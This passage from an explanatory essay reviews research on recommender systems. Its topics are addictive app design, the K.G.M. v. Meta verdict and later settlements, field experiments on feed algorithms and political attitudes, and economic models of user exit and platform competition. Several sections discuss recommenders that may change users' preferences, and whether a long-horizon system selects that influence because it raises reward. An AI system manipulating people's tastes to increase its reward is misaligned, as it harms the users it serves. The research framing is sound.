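For example, a customer expects to use a service 10 times a month but will actually use it 15 times. If the firm raises the price per use by $1 and cuts the monthly fee by $10, the customer expects to pay the same but ends up paying $5 more. A customer who correctly expected 15 uses would want a $15 cut in the fee. DellaVigna and Malmendier show that self-control problems reduce customers' welfare only if the customers are naive about them, because those who foresee their temptation can choose a contract that restrains it.

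A free app resembles an extreme version of this pricing, because joining costs nothing and users give it their attention each time they open it. This is only an analogy, since the paper covers industries such as credit cards, gambling and health clubs. Allcott and colleagues found some naivety among phone users. People who received neither the bonus nor any other help underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the surveys had just shown them their recent average.

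### Where the 31% comes from

To measure self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60% of participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on their apps. The tool blocked an app when its time ran out, but most participants could extend the limit, some only after a wait of up to 20 minutes.

In the last three weeks of the study, 78% of participants with the tool still had limits set below their original use. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced use of the six kinds of app by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which someone who already used their phone as planned would have little reason to do.

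Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They start from the 24-minute drop in daily use during the first three weeks with the tool, and assume that the limits removed all temptation. They then add the effect of habit, because giving in to temptation today raises the habit stock, which raises use later. In the long run, this increases the effect from 24 minutes a day to 48. The table shows the model's predictions for daily use in minutes.

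| | With temptation | Without temptation |
|---|---|---|
| With habit | 153 | 105 |
| Without habit | 78 | 54 |

The top row gives the difference of 48 minutes, or 31% of 153. The bottom row gives 24 minutes, which would be 16%. So half of the headline 31% comes from the habit equations. The experiment was too short to observe the long-run effect directly.

There is also some evidence against that half. According to the model, the limits should have reduced use by more and more as people's habits faded, but the reduction shrank slightly, to 19 minutes by the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have become less motivated to keep to their limits.

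The 31% may be too low if people could still be tempted to extend their limits, because the tool would then have removed only part of the problem. Most of the 19 alternative versions of the estimate are higher, as is one weighted to resemble the US population. On the other hand, the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and an ordinary settings menu would probably have had less effect. The apps also included web browsers, which people use for much besides social media. The 16% is close to what the experiment measured, while the 31% is a reasonable extrapolation that depends on how habits work over longer periods.

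Using the apps less had modest benefits. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Neither the bonus nor the limits had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

In *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song keep the 31% estimate but emphasize differences between people more. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the total loss to US users at about $20.3 billion a year. They also cite estimates that individual platforms give Americans benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a product and still be better off with it.

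The $20.3 billion figure leaves out habit. It is half of the 24 minutes multiplied by $1.09 an hour, the estimated strength of temptation, and scaled up to 254 million users. The experiment could not measure whether having a larger habit stock is itself pleasant or unpleasant, so it can't fully show whether the habit is good for people. The data are also from 2020, before short videos spread to most platforms, and cover only adults.

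The brief proposes calling a feature addictive, rather than merely engaging, if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. Under this definition, autoplay might be addictive for some users and convenient for others.

### Short videos and the point of fatigue

Newer data on short videos come from Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*. They used about a million records of viewing by 10,000 volunteers on one platform, and a second dataset on 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. Their equation is

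p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where p is how much the user likes the current video, C is the time spent on it (on a logarithmic scale), and T is a stock of earlier viewing in the same session. If w is positive, earlier viewing makes the current video more appealing.

They found a positive w in both datasets. By their measure, appeal rose for an average of 6.7 minutes in the first and 4.9 minutes in the second before fatigue set in. They found almost no such rise in data from the shopping site Taobao. Among the volunteers, w was close to zero for people who rarely watched and highest for those who watched a moderate amount.

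This is weak evidence of addiction. Xu and colleagues measure liking by the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video the user watched, so viewing time is on both sides of the equation. Someone may also watch successive videos for longer because the recommender has found a topic they enjoy. The stock resets to zero in each session and fades by 90% with each video, so it depends almost entirely on a single video. The results may describe how people get absorbed during one sitting, but they can't show whether months of viewing build a habit.

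Xu and colleagues also trained a language model to simulate viewers so they could test remedies for addiction. When they made the recommendations more varied, the simulated peak came after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7. However, they end by noting that companies could use the same mechanisms "to optimize platform growth". Since similar videos tire people, a company could work out when fatigue sets in and schedule videos to retain users without burning them out.

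This fits poorly with their proposed remedy. If similar videos tire people, varied ones might keep them watching longer, and The New York Times reported that YouTube's researchers had hoped for this effect. Either way, a patient company has a use for a model of addiction, even if its builders meant it as a safeguard.

### The verdict against Meta and Google

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the design of Instagram and YouTube had harmed a 20-year-old woman, who said that she had become addicted to them as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), a US law known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Her lawyers therefore focused on design features such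 as autoplay.

On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the dangers. It set damages at $6 million, half of them punitive. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million, according to Claims Journal (2026). KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reports that the jury also found that the companies had acted with malice. In California, malice can mean either intending to harm people or consciously disregarding their safety.

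Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and Google a new trial in June. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (quoted in The American Bazaar, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July. Meta argues that the case improperly gets around Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech.

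The verdict is relevant to the economics because it attaches a financial cost to designs that encourage compulsive use. It is much less informative about horizons, because a company can be negligent by pursuing this week's viewing time without regard for the consequences, and the jury did not have to decide whether either company had given up revenue to build habits. One person's case also can't show how common such harm is.

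Later cases have mostly ended without a verdict. A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, began in late October. Meta settled with both, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026) reported on November 2 that Snap had settled too. In the largest agreement, Meta settled in August with nearly every US state and territory for up to $18 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

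### What could make habits unprofitable

A defender of long horizons can reply that fatigue, regret and lawsuits reduce a company's later profits, so a patient company should avoid causing them. This is the lost-trust argument applied to the whole company, and it also depends on how large the losses are and when they occur.

Fatigue is the easiest of the three for a company to manage. Saig and Rosenfeld's breaks and Xu and colleagues' scheduling both keep people from tiring of a product, so either would help a company preserve the habit and retain its users.

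Regret seems common, but it seems to have little effect on use unless people get help. In Allcott and colleagues' first survey, more than half of participants said they used their phones too much, but only about 5% used an app to limit themselves. The large effect of the experimental tool suggests that companies could lose a lot of revenue to regret if phones or apps regularly prompted people to set limits. But the companies that would lose this revenue decide how prominent many such tools are. In a case against Meta, states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting a feature called "Take a Break" that few teenagers used, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety* (2026).

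Legal penalties can be large, but they arrive late. A company that discounts at 10% a year values a penalty it expects to pay in ten years at only 39% of its face value, and it may not expect to pay at all. For scale, $18 billion is about 60% of Facebook's worldwide profits in 2020. A recommender's reward doesn't include fines, however long its horizon, so penalties change what it shows only if managers change its objective or restrict what it can do.

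The states' agreement with Meta restricts the product directly. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use in $18B* (2026) describes a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for most teenagers, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and fewer notifications at night and during school. Teenagers could also choose a feed that isn't personalized. An independent auditor would check compliance, and most of the terms would last ten years. The daily limit would fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar steps, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

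Once a teenager reaches the two-hour daily limit, a stronger habit brings Meta no more viewing that day. But Meta still gains from strengthening the habit of a teenager who spends 40 minutes a day, and a critic quoted by Techopedia notes that infinite scroll and the personalized feed remain. The limits apply only to teenagers, so a habit kept within two hours a day could become more profitable when the user turns 18.

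## Do deployed recommenders change what people want?

Someone can spend more time on an app without wanting anything new from it, so experiments that measure only use don't establish whether recommendations change people's interests or opinions. Researchers have to infer what real people want, which they don't have to do with simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues proposed their method for estimating preference shifts in 2022, they noted that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate preferences. Several field experiments have since measured recommenders' influence, mostly on political attitudes.

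### Why a change in wants is hard to see

Clicks depend on what a feed offers as well as on what the user likes. Suppose a feed shows someone 10 woodworking videos and 90 comedy clips, and they click on 20% of each. Woodworking gets 2 of the 20 clicks. The next month the feed shows 50 of each, and the user still clicks on 20% of each. Woodworking now gets half of the clicks, although the user's tastes haven't changed. Dividing clicks by the number of videos shown corrects for this, but the resulting click rate could still rise without a change in taste if the recommender also became better at picking woodworking videos.

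Users also choose much of what they see. People who watch extreme political videos may have held extreme views before they found them. Their choices affect what the platform recommends next, which may affect their later views. Researchers can't tell from a log of this loop how it began.

Finally, people change even without a recommender. Random assignment accounts for this by comparing similar groups, but both groups still use a feed. If both feeds make people equally hostile to their political opponents, the experiment shows no effect. Researchers have used five main methods, and each leaves different questions open.

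| Method | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment with displayed ratings | Whether seeing a predicted rating changes the rating a person gives | Whether the person's taste changed or only the answer |
| Browser extension that reorders a real feed | The effect of more or less of a chosen kind of post | Effects on phone use and on what creators post |
| Switching users to another feed | The effect of a platform's real algorithm compared with an alternative | Which part of the algorithm matters, and what it had already changed |
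| Audit with scripted accounts | What a platform recommends after a given viewing history | Any effect on people, since no person is watching |
| Model fitted to interaction logs | A forecast of how users would change under a new recommender | Whether the model's assumptions about choice are right |

Carroll and colleagues have tried their method, the last one, only on simulated users. Its forecasts depend on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. If an app moves sports to the top of the screen and the rule ignores position, the extra clicks will look like a growing preference for sports. The logs should also come from many different recommenders, because a new one may show users sequences of items that no earlier user saw.

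### Ratings drift toward predictions

The laboratory work began with predicted ratings, such as a message that a viewer will probably give a show four stars. In a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether these predictions pull people's own ratings toward them, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

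In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Some read that a recommender expected them to give it 1.5 stars out of 5, and others read 4.5. Both numbers were invented. People who saw the prediction before the episode gave it an average of 2.78 stars if the prediction was low and 3.48 if it was high, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. When the message described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant.

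The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. Adomavicius and colleagues raised some of its predictions by 1.5 stars and lowered others by the same amount. Ratings in the two groups differed by about half a star, or 0.53 standard deviations. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions altered by various amounts. On average, each extra star in the prediction added 0.35 stars to the rating. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reports the same linear pattern.

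These effects are large, but they may not be changes in taste. In the first experiment, the prediction moved ratings just as much when people saw it after the episode, too late to change how they experienced it. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring probably happens while people are deciding what rating to give. Nobody checked whether those who gave higher ratings went on to watch more of the show.

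Anchoring still matters for measurement because it makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. If a system predicts 4 stars for a show that someone would otherwise rate 3, seeing the prediction might raise their rating to 3.35, which reduces the apparent error from 1 star to 0.65. Anwar and colleagues propose detecting temptation by comparing choices with ratings, but those ratings would have the same bias if users saw predictions first. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting the ratings afterwards works poorly, probably because anchoring varies between users and items. It is safer to collect ratings through an interface that avoids the bias.

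### Three months without the algorithm

Academics and Meta together ran the largest field experiments, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that moved a random group of users to chronological feeds for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but neither their political attitudes nor their *affective polarization* (hostility toward the opposing party) detectably changed.

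Two companion experiments on Facebook changed the ranked feed instead of replacing it. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) reports that cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The other experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 users for three months. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news and clicked less, but their polarization did not change.

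These experiments are good evidence that changing a Facebook feed for a few months does little to political attitudes on average. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of use. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that the experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarization in the US. It puts the effect of a month and a half of changed ranking at under 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1. If an effect of 0.03 recurred every month and a half and never faded, it would add up to 1.1 in less than five years. Nobody has shown that effects accumulate like this, and the Integrity Institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media is a major cause.

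### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Critics of YouTube have described a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Researchers have looked for it with scripted accounts, which automatically watch videos and record what the site recommends next. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these audits. Haroon and colleagues found that videos became slightly more extreme as their accounts followed successive recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave accounts the browsing histories of real users and found that YouTube soon stopped recommending extreme content once an account switched to moderate videos.

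In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote another study, says that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. This suggests that users' own choices matter more than the current recommendations. It doesn't show what shaped those choices, which could include earlier recommendations.

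Liu and colleagues therefore tested people on a copy of YouTube's interface, in four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 participants in total. In three of the experiments, participants started with an assigned video and then repeatedly chose from four recommendations. For one group, three of the four usually shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while the other group's recommendations were evenly split between the two sides. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole effect by assigning people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

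The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* found that slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering the final survey.

The slanted and balanced menus also differed only modestly. Someone who picked at random four times from the slanted menus would watch, on average, about half a video more from the opening video's side than someone with balanced menus. A committed partisan could watch only videos from their own side with either set of menus. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against rapid mass radicalization by recommendations, but weak evidence about the effects of months of viewing. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

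### Moving hostile posts up and down

A browser extension lets researchers change a real feed without the platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). The extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

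The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days and then had seven days of treatment. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in another. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported feelings 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group's, and those who saw more reported feelings 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The size of the effect is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer feelings runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the two treatments had about equal effects even though one cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised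 it by only 23%.

Anger and sadness, measured by a short survey inside the feed, also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. These effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Feelings toward the opposing party still differed then, but that survey took place the day after treatment ended, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, using a browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of desktop users for about six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides.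 The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

Across the five alternatives, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The effect was statistically significant at the 5% level, but polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so the evidence is only moderate. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence didn't detectably change. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

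Most social media use happens on phones, where the extension couldn't run, so the effects might be larger if a platform made the same changes itself. The posts might also be different, because creators would adapt to the new ranking.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people start using a feed algorithm, which the Meta experiments could not show. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. About 76% of the participants had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The main sample was 4,965 active users in the United States.

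Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those of people who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off changed the same index of views by 0.017 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarization.

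Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists than the chronological feed did, and some users new to the ranked feed began following these activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these users keep seeing the activists' posts after the algorithm is turned off. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm had about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

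This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect. Most of their participants had used a ranked feed before, so any change in whom they followed or what they believed had already happened, and three months of chronological order may not have reversed it. An experiment that switches an algorithm off can miss effects that persist without it.

Users had chosen their original feeds, which weakens the comparison. People who deliberately choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than people who never change the default. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. The result for switching the algorithm on is also based on only about 1,200 people, on one platform under one owner.

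### Reading the null and positive results together

| Experiment | Change | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video recommendations | About 23 minutes | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
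| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms switched off | 3 months | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | About 6 months | Affective polarization 0.027 standard deviations lower |

Duration alone doesn't explain the pattern, since one week on X produced an effect and three months on Facebook did not. It does matter for the shortest test, because 23 minutes leaves little time for an attitude to change. Among the longer tests, there is no sign that effects keep growing. Stray and colleagues' effect after months was no larger than Piccardi and colleagues' after a week, although the treatments differed. Stray and colleagues believe that six months is long enough for users to finish adjusting. If they are right, the Integrity Institute's worry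 that effects accumulate over years is less pressing for this outcome.

The type of change made to the feed seems to matter more. Chronological order and fewer like-minded sources alter a feed's political mix, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile content. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain makes this point, adding that the experiment took place during a heated election among people whose feeds were already full of politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* also supports it. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm than after reading a chronological feed. The survey doesn't show how long the feeling lasted.

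Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed opinions about current events, but they found no change in feelings toward the parties, which tend to be more stable. A study that measured only affective polarization would have reported no effect.

Some of the disagreement may also come from how results are labeled. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, which counts as a positive result. The Meta experiments count as a null result, although the Integrity Institute's upper figure for them is 0.03. Effects of this size are close to the limit of what either set of experiments could detect.

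### Tastes are harder to test than opinions

Much of this research is about politics, partly because political surveys have standard questions. None of these field experiments directly tests whether recommendations give people a lasting taste for outrage, or for woodworking, which is closer to the original dispute. A change in viewing alone would not show that they do. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges increased consumption of balanced news without detectably changing attitudes.

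After the Chinese bedtime campaign, users watched more games, but the recommender was also showing them more, so the increase doesn't establish that their tastes changed. Google's method for measuring ads blindness suggests a way to test this. Two groups of users would spend several months on different recommenders, then get the same menus of videos, chosen without personalization. If one group still picked games more often, its members' tastes or habits must have changed. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether the change lasted.

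### Side effect or selected influence

Even proof that a recommender changed its users doesn't show that it chose content because of that effect. Suppose a recommender shows someone true-crime videos because they click on them, and the person becomes more fearful. The fear is a *side effect* if the recommender would have shown the same videos even if fear didn't affect later clicks. It is *selected influence* if fearful users click more and the recommender shows the videos partly for that reason.

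A shorter horizon can remove influence that was selected because it increases later reward, but not influence that is only a side effect. To show that influence was selected, a study would have to establish that the recommender changed its users, that the changed users provided more reward, and that this extra reward affected what the recommender showed. The field experiments address only the first of these.

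The change in opinions on X looks more like a side effect. The ranking formula X published in 2023 gave posts no direct credit for what users might do later if their opinions changed. Conservative posts could have ranked highly because they drew reactions, or because of other company decisions. Tuning could still have selected weights that changed opinions if X compared users' activity over longer periods, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with an outer loop.

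There is little evidence on whether hostile users are worth more to a platform. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the less polarizing feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. These results suggest that reducing hostility doesn't always reduce engagement. They don't isolate the effect of a change in users' hostility on their value to the platform, because the feeds also showed different posts.

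### The missing experiment on horizons

A direct test would randomly assign people to two versions of a live recommender with the same reward but different discount factors, and measure what they want. None of the public studies discussed here does this, though an obscure or private one may exist. Pinterest's live test and YouTube's launch of a recommender with a longer horizon come closest, but their public results cover how people used the platforms rather than what interested them, and Pinterest also changed the reward.

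If the version with the higher discount factor changed people's tastes more, and toward content that kept them watching, that would be good evidence of selected influence. A third group could use a recommender that has the same long horizon but is not rewarded for changing its users, as in Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific method. Comparing the two long-horizon groups would then show how much of the change came from rewarding influence, provided the company could estimate how users would otherwise have developed.

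By the usual formula, such a test would need about 21,500 survey responses in each group to detect an effect as small as Stray and colleagues' 0.027 standard deviations, though surveying the same people before and after reduces the number. Stray and colleagues received 3,739 responses to their final survey. A large platform could easily recruit enough users, and only the platform can change its own recommender's discount factor.

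## Do exit and competition protect users?

A platform that harms its users should expect some to leave, and it earns nothing from those who do. The longer its horizon, the more each departure costs it. On this argument, a company with a long horizon will restrain itself even if its objective stays the same.

Suppose a platform earns 1 unit a month from each user and loses 1% of its users every month. A new feature would raise monthly earnings to 1.2 units per user but double the share of users who leave each month to 2%. A platform that considers only this month's earnings adds the feature. A platform that counts all future months equally expects 100 units from each user without the feature and 60 with it. The two options are equal at a monthly discount factor γ of about 0.96, which is an effective horizon of 26 months. A platform with a longer horizon leaves the feature out.

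As with lost trust, the argument works only if the harm costs the platform something, in this case by making people leave.

### Users who leave for good

Many theoretical models of recommenders assume that users stay no matter how bad the recommendations are. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. A *bandit* is a problem in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards. In a *departing bandit*, the choices also affect how long the user stays.

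A user clicks on a recommendation with probability P, which depends on the user's type and the item's category. A user who clicks stays for another recommendation, while a user who ignores the item leaves for good with probability Λ. The platform gets a reward of 1 for each click and doesn't know the user's type.

If all users are of one type and the platform sticks to one category, it can expect P/((1−P)Λ) clicks from each user. With Λ = 0.1, raising P from 0.8 to 0.9 increases expected clicks per user from 40 to 90. If users never left, the same improvement would add only one click for every ten recommendations. The possibility of exit therefore makes pleasing the user much more valuable.

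But a platform that plans for departures may not try to keep every user. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with two types of user and two categories of item, which we can call sports and economics. Users leave as soon as they ignore an item.

| User type | Share of users | Chance of clicking on sports | Chance of clicking on economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fans | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 28% | 39% |

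The best policy recommends economics six times, then sports for as long as the user stays. At the switch, sports is still less likely to get a click than economics, at about 38% compared with 39%. Switching therefore slightly raises the risk of losing the user immediately, but sports fans who stay will click for longer. The gain is tiny here, but the example shows that a platform maximizing total clicks can knowingly drive some users away.

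### What exit doesn't punish

In this model, a user can leave only after ignoring a recommendation. Anything that makes clicks more likely therefore makes departures less likely, whether it improves the recommendation or changes the user. If a recommender cultivates a taste that raises P from 0.8 to 0.9, the chance of losing the user at each step falls from 2% to 1%. Even disappointing clickbait keeps the user if it gets the click. Ben-Porat and colleagues hold preferences fixed because they are studying how a platform can learn people's tastes without losing them, so they don't test manipulation.

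Real people can also leave because they regret a click or dislike what an app is doing to them. But Bob, once converted to conspiracy theories, is pleased with his recommendations and has no reason to leave. Most of Sparr's simulated users stayed while the recommender moved them to political extremes. Other people are dissatisfied but find it hard to stop, like the phone users in Allcott and colleagues' study who said they used their phones too much. The threat of exit gives a platform a reason to avoid boring or disappointing people, but little reason to avoid influence that leaves them content or unable to quit.

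### When competition makes apps more addictive

Competition should make exit a stronger threat, since users have somewhere else to go. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, show that it can also make platforms worse. In their model, each platform k offers a free service, chooses its addictiveness dₖ, and earns revenue in proportion to the attention aₖ it gets. The user observes these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides their attention to maximize

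Σ u(aₖ, dₖ) − C(Σ aₖ)

Here u is the user's benefit from one platform, and C is the user's loss from the total attention they give, such as the value of doing something else. Total attention can't exceed A.

Addictiveness has two effects in the model. It lowers the benefit u at any given level of attention, so people would rather join a less addictive platform. But it raises the extra benefit from each additional minute, so people who have joined spend longer on a more addictive one. One of Ichihashi and Kim's examples is

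u(a, d) = 1 − e^(d−a), with C = 0.5 per unit of attention

With a single platform and no binding cap, a user spends 0.69 units of attention and gets a net benefit of 0.15 if the service has d = 0. At d = 0.2, the user spends 0.89 units and the net benefit falls to 0.05.

The table shows what happens in this example when platforms choose d to maximize attention.

| Attention available (A) | Addictiveness with one platform | Addictiveness with two | User's benefit with one | User's benefit with two |
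|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the top row, attention is scarce. The user would spend all of it even on a service that isn't addictive, so a single platform gains nothing from being addictive. With two platforms, each can take attention from the other by becoming a little more addictive. Both do so, but they still split the user's attention equally, and the user is worse off.

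When users have more attention to give, a single platform can draw more of it by raising d, and it does so until the user is indifferent between joining and staying away. A competitor limits this because the user can skip one platform and spend the time on the other. In the example, competition helps users once A exceeds about 0.81, but the benefit disappears when A reaches 2, because the user then has enough attention for both platforms and each can behave as if it were alone.

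The result for scarce attention depends on an assumption. A single platform neither gains nor loses from addictiveness in that case, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it chooses what is best for the user. If it chose the highest d that the user would accept, competition would help even when attention is scarce. They show that the assumption is unnecessary if making a service addictive costs money. When that cost is high enough, competing platforms are more addictive than platforms that coordinate, however much attention is available. The companies would then earn more if they all accepted a limit on addictiveness.

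The result for plentiful attention depends on users foreseeing how the service will affect them. In one interpretation of the model, a far-sighted self, similar to the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, decides whether to join, and short-sighted selves decide how long to stay. If people underestimate how addictive a service will be, they will join anyway, and the threat of staying away will restrain the platform less. Allcott and colleagues found that phone users barely adjusted their use in advance, which suggests that this is a real concern.

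### Usage caps and subscriptions

A regulator could limit how long people spend on platforms. With a single platform, a cap of 0.69 in the example removes any gain from addictiveness and gives the user the best possible outcome. No cap on total use can do this when there are two platforms, because each still has an incentive to take a larger share of the allowed time.

A cap on total use can still help. If A is 2, two competing platforms leave the user with a benefit of zero. The best cap on total use, about 0.55, raises the benefit to 0.11. A separate cap of 0.69 on each platform raises it to 0.31, because neither platform can then gain by taking time from the other. The states' settlement with Meta, which limits teenagers' time on one company's apps, is closer to a separate cap on each platform.

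People in the model wouldn't adopt a cap on their own. One person's cap doesn't change how a company designs a product for millions, so nobody gains by adopting one alone, though everyone might gain if they all did it together.

Ichihashi and Kim also consider platforms that charge a flat subscription and earn nothing from attention. These platforms choose zero addictiveness, but users can still end up worse off than with free services. In the example with two platforms, A = 1 and no cost of attention, users get a benefit of 0.56 from free services and 0.48 from subscriptions. When services are addictive, a user who drops one gains more by spending the time on the other, so each platform has to offer more to avoid being dropped.

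### Competing through data

A newcomer with a better recommender may fail to attract users because it has less data. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that each choose a learning algorithm to attract as many users as possible. Users pick the platform with the better recommendations over time, which depend on both the algorithm and how many other people supply it with data.

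With only one user, competition gives that user the best available algorithm. With many users and separate data, the outcome for users can fall anywhere from what the best algorithm could achieve with one person's data to what it could achieve with everyone's.

For example, an established platform with a mediocre algorithm might give each user a benefit of 7. A rival's better algorithm would give everyone 9 if they all moved, but only 5 to someone who moved alone. Nobody moves first, so the established platform can let the benefit it provides fall almost to 5 before anyone has a reason to leave.

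Regulators could require platforms to share data, so that a large user base no longer makes up for a bad algorithm. But a recommender has to try unfamiliar items to learn which are good, and the users who see them risk getting bad recommendations. If data are shared, each user would prefer a platform that leaves this testing to other platforms' users. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that platforms can then test too few unfamiliar items, leaving everyone with worse recommendations.

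The model assumes that all users have the same tastes and stay with the platform they first choose, which makes exit harder than it really is. It also concerns recommendation quality, not influence on users. Still, it shows that people can stay on a platform when all of them would be better off elsewhere.

### The case against Meta

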